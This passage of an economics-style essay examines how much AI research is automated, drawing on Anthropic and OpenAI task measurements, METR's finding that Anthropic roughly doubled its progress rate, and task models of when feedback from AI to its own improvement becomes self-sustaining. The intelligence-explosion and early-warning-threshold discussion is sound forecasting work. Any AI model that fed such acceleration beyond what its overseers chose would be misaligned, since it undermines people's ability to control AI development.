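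The list of research tasks also changes. In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic found that 27 percent of the work its staff did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done. AI's share of all the work in a laboratory can therefore grow faster than its share of the work people used to do. AI also creates tasks for people. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect that human work could shift toward checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly.

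Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, some of which need no task list. Companies could report how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, how they divide their computing power, and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as chips, instead of pay. If AI replaces researchers, capital's share should rise, but it would also rise if experiments got bigger and AI did none of the research. Headcount might not fall even if AI does more of the research, since a laboratory that can finish more projects may hire more people, as laboratories did after FORTRAN. For reasons like these, Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together.

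*When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure the automation of AI research. It adds that new data may not settle the disagreement over whether progress will speed up or level off, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

### Inside Anthropic

The most detailed measurement comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic. They divided the company's work on its models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and used Epoch AI's scale to rate how much of the work Claude did each month.

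In August 2025, AI only assisted with most of the work. Globaia reports that a year later, AI was collaborating or leading on more than 90 percent of it. Claude led on 26 percent and fully automated none. Leading meant that Claude took a high-level request and did most of the task before a person approved the result. The share Claude led rose every month from 1 percent in March 2026, to 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26 percent.

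The same ratings can therefore produce very different coverage figures. The table below applies four rules and gives the task model's ceiling on research output for each at σ = 0.5, as a multiple of output without AI. The calculations use exactly 90 percent for "more than 90 percent", and the mixed rule uses the half weight from Anthropic's labor-market study.

| Rule for "done by AI" | Coverage | Ceiling |
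|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates the task | 0% | 1 |
| AI leads | 26% | 1.8 |
| AI leads, plus half of what it collaborates on | 58% | 5.7 |
| AI leads or collaborates | 90% | 100 |

In the task model, a covered task needs no human time, and strictly speaking none of Anthropic's tasks meets that standard. The loosest rule for counting tasks as covered is the least plausible, because a researcher who refines an analysis with Claude for an afternoon still spends that time on the task. Counting only the tasks that Claude leads seems closer to the model's definition, as long as writing the request and approving the result take little time.

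Even the 26 percent figure might be too low, depending on how Anthropic weights tasks. Suppose coding and design each used to take 50 hours, and Claude now leads the coding, so a person spends only 5 hours on it. Claude leads half of the work if tasks are weighted by the old hours, but only 9 percent (5 of 55 hours) if they are weighted by the new ones. If Anthropic uses the hours its staff spend now, 26 percent understates how much of their former work Claude has taken over.

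Favaro and Wright used Claude to produce the ratings and compared them with ratings from staff. Claude's ratings matched the staff's exactly 59 percent of the time and were within one level 97 percent of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35 percent of the time, so Claude's ratings were no more erratic than the staff's. But collaborating and leading are only one level apart, and the ceiling is very sensitive to that difference. Tadepalli points out that Favaro and Wright published only the totals, not the task list or the rating for each task, so outsiders cannot redo the calculation with their own rule.

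According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company was merging into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A change that large in fifteen months doesn't by itself distinguish AI from older tools, because FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions at its sites within about eighteen months.

In a better test of research ability, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses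 and designed every experiment.

The agents had about ten times as many hours as the two people, if the people worked ordinary weeks. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Still, a compiler could not have done any of the agents' work, which included tasks from the "design" and "analyze" phases that people using earlier tools had to do themselves.

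Anthropic also looked for signs that Claude can judge what to do next. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whose next step was better. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. Claude improved on the same set of hard cases, but the results don't show that it has better judgment than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

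### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI found that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Until June, the agents had run for less total time than people had worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure adds up the running time of all agents, including those that other agents start, and equals 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. The figure doesn't measure how many researchers' work the agents did, and neither does Anthropic's ratio of six agent-hours to each hour its employees worked.

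The median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices the company charges customers. At the 90th percentile, the figure was above $7,000. OpenAI defines "researcher" broadly, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Spending of this kind would show up in capital's share.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's phases. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, all categories had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model produces, and a research plan is shorter than a program, so planning would be a small share even if agents did all of it. OpenAI says separately that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

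Agents had also taken over some of the help that colleagues used to give. During 2026, attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The headcount claim looks true for this one task, since a team short of troubleshooters could now add agents instead of people.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at what researchers asked. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. The analysis leaves out sessions with an unclear outcome. If "done by AI" means done without help, AI did fewer than half of even the successful tasks of this length. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern".

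### Estimates from the length of tasks

Outsiders cannot directly observe how fast coverage grows, so Tadepalli estimates it from a public measurement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The longest time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

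Tadepalli makes four assumptions:

- The time a task takes a human expert measures how difficult it is.
- A model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.
- Each task counts in proportion to the hours it takes.
- The hours that people spend on long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, a pattern in which a few very long tasks hold a predictable share of the total.

Under these assumptions, the human-only share of the work is proportional to h^(−k), where h is the time horizon and k measures how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer, so each doubling of h multiplies that share by 2^(−k). Tadepalli estimates k = 1.31 from 96 tasks on which METR had timed skilled people, which means each doubling reduces the human-only share to 40 percent of its previous value. If people still did half of the work, three successive doublings would reduce their share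 to 20 percent, then 8, then about 3.

The plausible range for k is wide, from 0.52 to 1.87, which implies that each doubling automates between 30 and 73 percent of the remaining work. The method also gives only a rate of change, so it can't establish whether people do half of AI research today or a tenth.

Anthropic's ratings allow a rough check of Tadepalli's conversion. Between March and August 2026, the share of work that Claude did not lead fell from 99 to 74 percent, a drop of about a quarter. The time horizon should have doubled a little more than once in those five months, which would have cut the human-only share by about 65 percent on Tadepalli's central estimate, or about 34 percent with his lowest value of k. The observed drop was smaller than either, perhaps because staff take a while to hand over work that AI can already do. Tadepalli's coverage concerns what AI is able to do,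 while Anthropic's ratings concern how it is used. The conversion may also be too optimistic.

The first assumption may be wrong. Deciding how to divide a laboratory's computing power may take a few people an afternoon, far less time than many programming jobs that AI now leads. Yet Epoch AI rates that decision near the bottom of its scale. If short tasks can be among the last to be automated, a longer time horizon will lead to less automation than the formula implies.

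The second assumption, a sharp line between tasks a model can and cannot do, is an approximation. Tadepalli defends it with a model from Toby Ord, in which an AI system has a constant chance of failing for each hour of human work in a task. Suppose a system has a time horizon of 16 hours, which METR gave as a minimum for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. It would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. The success rate used as the cutoff hardly affects the growth rate, which is all Tadepalli needs, but it greatly affects estimates of how much work a laboratory can hand over today.

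### Faster staff and faster progress

Coverage measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done. Anthropic has published two figures about speed. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

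Using the code figure, Thomas Kwa of METR calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' total output in every standard economic model he tried, assuming a line of code is worth as much as before (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree. The task model helps show why the gain is hard to estimate. Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time and σ is 0.5. If agents produce eight times as much code and free all of that time for other work, output rises 3.2-fold. If directing and reviewing the agents takes up all the time saved, output rises only 1.8-fold. If the extra code is mostly of little use, so that eight times the lines are worth only twice as much, the two results fall to 2-fold and 1.3-fold.

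Surveys have their own problems. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing of the questions, and METR's earlier research on how poorly people calibrate such answers. Experiments are also getting harder to run. METR (2026) asked software developers to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. One admitted leaving out tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. An experiment that omits the tasks where AI helps most will underestimate AI's effect.

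Even an accurate fourfold figure would not mean that AI progress had become four times faster. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research explains the difference. It takes "four times more productive" to mean that AI helps as much as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings at four times normal speed, which it calls *serial labor acceleration*. It then makes two adjustments.

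Employees are only one input to research, and the computing power for experiments has not quadrupled. Redwood Research assumes that progress in algorithms is proportional to

(staff speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If staff work four times as fast and computing power stays the same, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. In this estimate, better algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from using more computing power to train models, and faster staff do not speed up that part. Overall progress speeds up by (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3, or about 1.75 times.

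Redwood Research is unsure about the exponent on staff speed and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The next table shows the resulting pace of AI progress.

| Staff speed | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 times | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The formula implicitly assumes a compute elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, with the same weights, fourfold staff speed would raise overall progress only about 1.5-fold. Nobody knows the right elasticity, so the 1.75 is only a reasonable central guess.

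Redwood Research also doubted that the staff had sped up fourfold, and guessed with low confidence that the figure was 1.55 times. Part of the gap may come from how people interpret the question. An employee may be right that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, but much of that work wouldn't have seemed worth doing without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. No manager would have assigned someone to that for four years, so the laboratory did not gain four years of research. Anthropic's March poll tried to avoid this problem by asking about projects that people would have worked on anyway.

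Anthropic's estimate of how much staff productivity speeds up progress was much lower than Redwood Research's. The company said that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times what it had observed, or around fortyfold. The required gain is about 5.3-fold by Redwood Research's formula, and about eightfold by its reading of a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish its model, since a company that believes the fortyfold figure will see little cause for alarm until very late.

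### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Researchers can measure how fast models improve instead of asking people how productive they feel. METR (2026) pointed out in July that this measure lags, because a gain is visible only once a model has it, and that crediting the gain to AI requires estimating how much human researchers and training compute contributed.

In autumn, METR staff had unusual access to Anthropic and spent 11 weeks studying research there. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they examined test results for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic let it use its models for free.

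METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and then. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower estimate: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

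Faster progress may have causes other than AI. Epoch AI found that growth in scores on its index had already sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when companies began training models to reason at length. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the recent doubling comes on top of that earlier speedup. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent doubling, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Globaia adds an objection from the newsletter Scheme that a one-time jump, perhaps from a single larger training run, fits the data as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next.

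The largest weakness is that hardly anyone can check the work. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it lists what it had to leave out.

Anthropic's own position was close to METR's, at least in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading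 indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR attributes the speedup mainly to AI that helps researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". This fits Favaro and Wright's finding that Claude fully automated none of the work. The strictest rule for "done by AI" is therefore the wrong one for predicting speed, because it gives zero coverage, and the task model then allows no speedup.

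METR's estimate also implies a rough minimum for coverage. If AI is responsible for 80 percent of a doubling, it alone speeds up progress by 1.7 to 1.8 times. By Redwood Research's central formula, that requires staff to work about four times as fast, a figure Redwood found hard to believe in the spring. In the task model, a fourfold gain requires coverage of at least 50 percent if σ is 0.5, and at least 75 percent if σ is 0. Both are well above the 26 percent of work that Claude led in August. Either AI's help on the other tasks contributes a lot, or one of these estimates is wrong. The weakest may be METR's doubling, since it applies to tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work could be slower.

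## At what point would a difference of degree become a difference in kind?

Task coverage and the amount of work AI systems can supply both grow gradually, which could suggest that AI will only ever differ from a compiler in degree. In a draft of their chapter, Aghion, Jones and Jones adopt this view as a working assumption, suggesting that AI may be the next phase of automation "rather than a discrete break". They consider the assumption useful because past experience could then inform forecasts.

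Two things can be different even when the boundary between them is blurred, as day and night are, though no single minute separates them. A quantity that changes smoothly can also have a sharp threshold. In a nuclear reactor, each atom that splits can cause others to split. The reaction dies out if each causes 0.99 others to split on average and grows if each causes 1.01, a difference of about 2 percent.

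At least five economic quantities could have such a threshold in research: task coverage, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the value of one more researcher, the supply of AI labor, and the strength of the feedback from AI to its own improvement. Whether AI can work without supervision is a separate question. Because calculators and compilers are tools, a threshold can separate labor from tools only if neither of them ever crossed it.

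### Full coverage

The ceiling on research output disappears when AI can do 100 percent of research tasks. Until then, growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve", according to Aghion and colleagues. Karnofsky's reply to the past-tools argument relied on the 100 percent threshold.

Full coverage is the simplest candidate in theory, but it may be hard to notice in practice. At 99.99 percent coverage and σ = 0.5, the ceiling on research output is 100 million times the original level. No laboratory would have enough chips to approach it, so covering the last hundredth of a percent would make no practical difference.

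If AI labor is scarce, extending AI's abilities to even the last quarter of the tasks may not increase output. In the earlier example of a laboratory with three times as much AI labor as human labor, output stopped rising once AI could do 75 percent of the tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automation from "automatability", which they define as AI making improvements by itself that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost. People might keep their jobs after that point because of regulation or slow adoption, so staffing would be a poor guide to whether a laboratory had reached it. A better sign would be a trial in which AI systems working alone matched a human team with the same budget on every kind of project the laboratory undertakes.

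New tasks could keep moving the threshold further away. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, warn that extrapolating from a fixed list of tasks may badly underestimate the distance to full automation. They also argue that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, so machines that reproduced all of them could do any new task a person could. That seems right, but it means that anyone who says machines can do every research task is claiming that they have all the human abilities research might require, and no list of current tasks can confirm that.

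Calculators and compilers took over all the work only in narrow jobs. Electronic machines crossed that threshold for human computers, whose occupation they ended. Neither calculators nor compilers came close to crossing it for a research project, let alone a whole field.

### An elasticity of substitution of 1

The ceiling also disappears if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, reaches 1. Extra work on the tasks AI can do would then always make up for a shortage of work on the others, though perhaps very inefficiently. At 50 percent coverage, the ceiling is 4 times the original output if σ is 0.5 and 1,024 times if σ is 0.9.

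Research output does not jump at this point. Suppose coverage is 50 percent and a laboratory has AI labor equal to 300 researchers for each person. The task model gives 22 times the original output at σ = 0.9, 35 times at σ = 1 and 50 times at σ = 1.1. The difference in kind appears only as AI labor grows without limit.

A laboratory could look for this threshold by running more and more copies of the same model, which would keep coverage fixed, and checking whether research output levels off. If it did, σ would be below 1, provided that the laboratory also had enough computing power for experiments. If output kept rising, σ might still be below 1, at 0.9 for example, with a ceiling too high for the experiment to reach.

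The history of computing is a crude version of this experiment. Suppose arithmetic made up 10 percent of research, and its supply grew 100 million times over 50 years, as Jones's comparison of transistors suggests. Research output would have risen about sixfold, or nearly 4 percent a year, if σ were 1, but by less than a quarter if σ were 0.5. Nobody noticed a sixfold rise, which suggests σ is below 1, but problems that kept getting harder could have hidden much of the rise.

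Trammell and Korinek's central question is a similar one about the whole economy, whether AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth by itself. They put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at no more than 1. But their review also shows that capital can become a perfect substitute for an *additional* worker while tasks remain complements. The same can happen in a laboratory where σ never changes.

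### The value of one more researcher

Take the laboratory whose AI labor is three times its human labor, so that X = 3L, and let σ be 0.5. Until coverage reaches 75 percent, the formula from Tadepalli for research capacity simplifies to

R = 1 / [α²/X + (1−α)²/L]

The value of one more researcher is the rate at which R rises with L, and the value of one more AI worker is the rate at which it rises with X. Measuring everything in units of the existing staff, so that L = 1 and X = 3, gives

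value of one more researcher = [(1−α) × R]²

value of one more AI worker = [α × R / 3]²

At 50 percent coverage, R is 1/(0.25/3 + 0.25), which equals 3. One more researcher therefore adds (0.5 × 3)², or 2.25, and one more AI worker adds (0.5 × 3/3)², or 0.25.

| Task coverage | Research capacity | One more researcher adds | One more AI worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 0.02 |
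| 50% | 3 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 4 | 1 | 1 |

As coverage rises to 50 percent, people become more valuable because they concentrate on the tasks that limit total output. Above 50 percent, their value falls because fewer tasks need them. From 75 percent onward, research capacity is L + X, so one more person adds exactly as much as one more AI worker. The headcount claim is then literally true, even though at 75 percent a quarter of the tasks are still human-only. The laboratory already has enough people for those tasks, so a new recruit would in effect free somebody to do work that AI can also do.

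With more AI labor, this threshold comes later and people are worth more before it.

| AI labor per person | Highest value of one more researcher | Coverage at that peak | Coverage where the values become equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 30 | 10.8 | 82% | 96.8% |
| 300 | 84 | 94% | 99.7% |

In a laboratory with 300 AI workers per person, the value of a researcher could therefore rise 84-fold and then fall back to its starting level over the last few points of coverage. High and rising pay for researchers does not show that AI will remain a tool, because the model also predicts high and rising pay as this threshold approaches.

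A laboratory crosses the threshold when its human-only share falls below L/(L+X), which itself shrinks as AI labor grows. Tadepalli's central estimates of progress from software alone imply that the human-only share falls by about 69 percent a year, while the AI labor available from a fixed stock of chips grows 2.5-fold. A laboratory that started at 50 percent coverage with X = 3L would cross the threshold after about two years, at roughly 95 percent coverage. This illustration relies on uncertain past trends, and buying more chips would affect both the human-only share and the threshold.

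*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) applies a similar model to the whole economy, with automation becoming complete at a definite date. In Trammell and Korinek's summary of the results, wages show the same rise and fall, then stagnate at a low level once machines and people are substitutes. If automation extends to research itself, wages may still collapse at first, but faster technological progress then raises them again, so people could become richer after losing their special value in production.

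An observer could look for two signs that the difference had become one of kind. A laboratory would be willing to pay no more for a person than for an equal amount of AI labor, and its researchers would start returning to tasks that AI can do. Calculators produced the first sign in one occupation, since a laboratory with an electronic computer had little reason to pay extra for a person who only did arithmetic. Across research as a whole, calculators and compilers seem to have kept raising the value of human work, because they made people who could choose the right calculation more valuable.

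### Supply that does not depend on population

In the long run, population limits the supply of human researchers. The supply of AI labor equals the number of chips running AI researchers times the research each chip can do. Tadepalli compares efficiency improvements to population growth for automated researchers.

Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. That capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years. The estimate assumes that a brain performs about 10^15 computations per second, and it does not address whether such software exists.

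Research effort growing much faster than the number of researchers would be a sign of a difference in kind, and this may already be happening. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. No laboratory could have hired and trained programmers at that rate.

Calculators and compilers crossed this threshold long ago. Since machines took over arithmetic, its supply has depended on factories rather than population, and copying a compiler costs almost nothing. Supply can distinguish AI from these tools only when combined with coverage, the share of research work AI can do. At 10 percent coverage, even unlimited AI labor adds little to research.

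An elastic supply of researchers does not guarantee fast growth either. In a standard model that Trammell and Korinek use, the long-run growth rate of technology equals the population growth rate multiplied by λ/β, where λ measures how much research speeds up when more people do it at once and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ/β is one-third, population growth of 1 percent a year supports technological growth of a third of a percent. If machines took over all research but none of the production of goods, technological growth would rise only to half a percent, because the economy would still need workers to build the machines.

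The result depends heavily on the ratio. Trammell and Korinek also cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers has declined as a larger share of the population has gone into research. Allowing for this decline raises the ratio to about three-fifths. AI developers could avoid the decline by copying their best model. In the same example, automating research would then raise long-run growth from 0.6 to 1.5 percent a year.

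Both figures leave out the transition. Trammell and Korinek expect that growth could be much faster while society moves more of its resources into computing, and that this burst might bring forward the automation of everything else. They also describe a less favorable possibility, in which research consists largely of steps that must be done in sequence. Growth would then have a maximum rate, no matter how many researchers there were.

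### Feedback strong enough to sustain itself

Older tools also helped to build their successors, so AI that improves AI is not entirely new. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which power the software that engineers use to design better chips.

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so that it can translate its own source code. Suppose they add a technique that makes the compiled programs run 10 percent faster. The old compiler turns the improved source code into a new compiler, which produces faster programs but doesn't run faster itself. The new compiler then translates the same source code again, producing a compiler that also runs faster. A third translation normally produces exactly the same program as the second, so any further gain requires someone to come up with another idea.

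METR notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback in which a technology helps improve itself, while others reserve it for feedback that produces accelerating growth or needs no people. In the broad sense, compilers have been improving themselves for decades. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration with no growth in the number of people or chips. It is if a 1 percent improvement in the technology raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 percent, because the growth rate then rises as the technology improves.

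A technology can have feedback and still fail this test, as chips do. According to Trammell and Korinek, the workforce in chip research grew about a fifth as fast as chip efficiency, which would make λ/β about 5 if other industries contributed nothing. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.2. With a fixed number of researchers, doubling chip efficiency raises the rate of improvement 1.74-fold, which is less than double, so growth slows. But if programs running on the chips did all of the research, doubling efficiency would also double the research effort. The rate of improvement would rise almost 3.5-fold, and growth would accelerate. On these numbers, chip research was productive enough to sustain acceleration, but design software did too little of the research for that to happen.

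### Tadepalli's two conditions

For AI, Tadepalli finds that two things have to improve fast enough at the same time. Each doubling of cumulative research must more than double

- **efficiency**, the amount of AI labor that a given stock of chips supplies, and
- **the human ceiling**, the most research that could be done at the current coverage with unlimited AI labor.

The conditions are λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β. When AI technology improves by 1 percent, η is the percentage rise in efficiency and μ is the percentage fall in the share of tasks only humans can do. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the human-only tasks become the bottleneck. If only coverage expands fast enough, a nearly fixed amount of AI labor has to spread over more and more tasks.

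Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, his term for coverage. Both must exceed 1. The efficiency figure compares the growth in AI's efficiency on fixed tasks, about 2.5-fold a year, with the growth in research staff at leading laboratories, about 2.4-fold a year. At these returns, each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the required doubling, but raises the human ceiling about 11-fold.

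Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, which drew their inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence. He says this figure is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. In another 37 percent, efficiency was the only obstacle. His sources for efficiency progress range from 9 percent to more than threefold a year, and lowering his central estimate of the return by about 6 percent would reverse the conclusion, even without a shortage of computing power for experiments.

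Self-sustaining acceleration can come before full coverage because the conditions for it depend on how fast the human-only share shrinks, not on whether that share reaches zero. In Tadepalli's equations, the share never reaches zero. In an invented example, two laboratories start with 50 percent coverage and AI labor equal to three times their human labor, and σ is 0.5. Every round of improvement takes twice as much research as the last and halves the human-only share. Each round also triples the AI labor that the same chips supply in Laboratory A, but raises it by only 50 percent in Laboratory B.

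| Round | Human-only share during the round | Length in Laboratory A | Length in Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 25% | 9 months | 14 months |
| 3 | 12.5% | 6 months | 19 months |
| 4 | 6.25% | 4 months | 26 months |

Laboratory A keeps speeding up even though it always needs people. Laboratory B has the same coverage throughout but keeps slowing down, and it would slow down even if AI took over the last human-only task, because its AI labor grows more slowly than the difficulty of research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reject this inference because even full automation is not enough to cause an explosion if each improvement is sufficiently harder to find than the last.

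### More than one feedback loop

AI can also speed up its own progress by improving chips, or by earning money that pays for more of them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy where research in each sector helps the others and part of the extra output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough.

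The 5 percent figure shows that an economy could cross the feedback threshold while people still did nearly all of its work outside software. But the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated from the start, so it can't show that today's partial automation would be enough.

An earlier qualitative assessment, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, estimated the chance that each of three feedback loops would sustain acceleration once AI has automated the research: about 50 percent for software alone, 65 percent for chip technology alone and 80 percent for chip production alone. Loops that involve building chips and factories would probably take longer to complete each cycle than software loops, so the most likely acceleration may not be the fastest.

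The field as a whole may cross the threshold even if no single laboratory does. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model of several research organizations, which implies that sharing improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no organization would be on its own. The transition depends on how the feedback is structured and need not occur at any particular level of AI capability. Even a thorough test of one AI model could therefore miss it.

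### Why runaway growth is harder to reach

In Tadepalli's equations, any self-sustaining acceleration takes AI progress to infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, August 2026) argues that this conclusion comes from treating feedback as continuous. Real feedback comes in rounds, because somebody or something has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. A finite number of rounds can produce only finite progress, however large the gain from each. Progress could become infinite by a fixed date only if the rounds got shorter so quickly that infinitely many took place before then.

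If each round takes half as long as the previous one, starting at 12 months, an infinite series of rounds fits into 24 months. If the nth round instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the rounds shorten too slowly, and their total length grows without limit. In Laboratory A, each round eventually takes about two-thirds as long as the previous one, and the whole infinite series would fit into about 40 months.

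No real laboratory could do that. If training and testing a new system took at least a month, Laboratory A would reach this limit in its eighth round. From then on its AI labor would triple every month, a very fast but constant rate of growth. The paper predicts a similar pattern, with growth accelerating while AI shortens the rounds, then holding steady at a pace set by the machines, and finally reaching a plateau.

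This is a convincing objection to forecasts of infinite progress, but it does little to undermine the feedback threshold. A laboratory's progress can still go from slowing down to speeding up, even if the acceleration later ends. A large enough difference in degree could matter as much as a difference in kind. The paper also warns that research at ten times the human pace would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the growth curve.

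Acceleration could also end early because AI helps with only some parts of building a model. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". For example, if the software that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50 percent of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double it. After that, progress depends on other parts, which AI may not be improving.

The direct sign of self-sustaining acceleration would be AI progress that kept speeding up while a laboratory's staff and chips stayed the same. Nobody has observed this, because leading laboratories keep adding both. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast does not establish that acceleration is self-sustaining. Even measurements over a few rounds of improvement would be weak evidence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that whether growth runs away depends on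 all the later rounds, which can differ from the measured ones.

### Different thresholds, different answers

One more researcher becomes worth more in Laboratory A, the slower of the two, than in Laboratory B. In Laboratory A, the value rises from 2.25 in the first round to 4, 8 and then 18, because AI labor grows faster than the human-only share shrinks. In Laboratory B, it falls from 2.25 to 1.8, and from the third round a person adds exactly as much as one more AI worker.

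A manager deciding whom to hire would therefore call the AI in Laboratory B labor and the AI in Laboratory A a tool that makes people more valuable. Someone worried about runaway progress would instead call the AI in Laboratory A labor, because only that laboratory has self-sustaining acceleration. Neither laboratory has reached full coverage, and σ is 0.5 in both. By the supply threshold, the AI in both laboratories is labor, but so is a calculator. "Labor" has no single boundary here, because the two laboratories have automated the same share of research, yet whether each one's AI counts as labor depends on the threshold used.

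## Does working without supervision make an AI system a researcher?

Autonomy seems a natural way to distinguish a researcher from a tool, because a colleague can work on a problem alone and return with a result, while a calculator does nothing until someone presses a key.

### Advisers and co-workers

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) makes the best economic case for this line. It compares two kinds of AI that have the same knowledge, one that can only advise people and one that can also take on jobs of its own.

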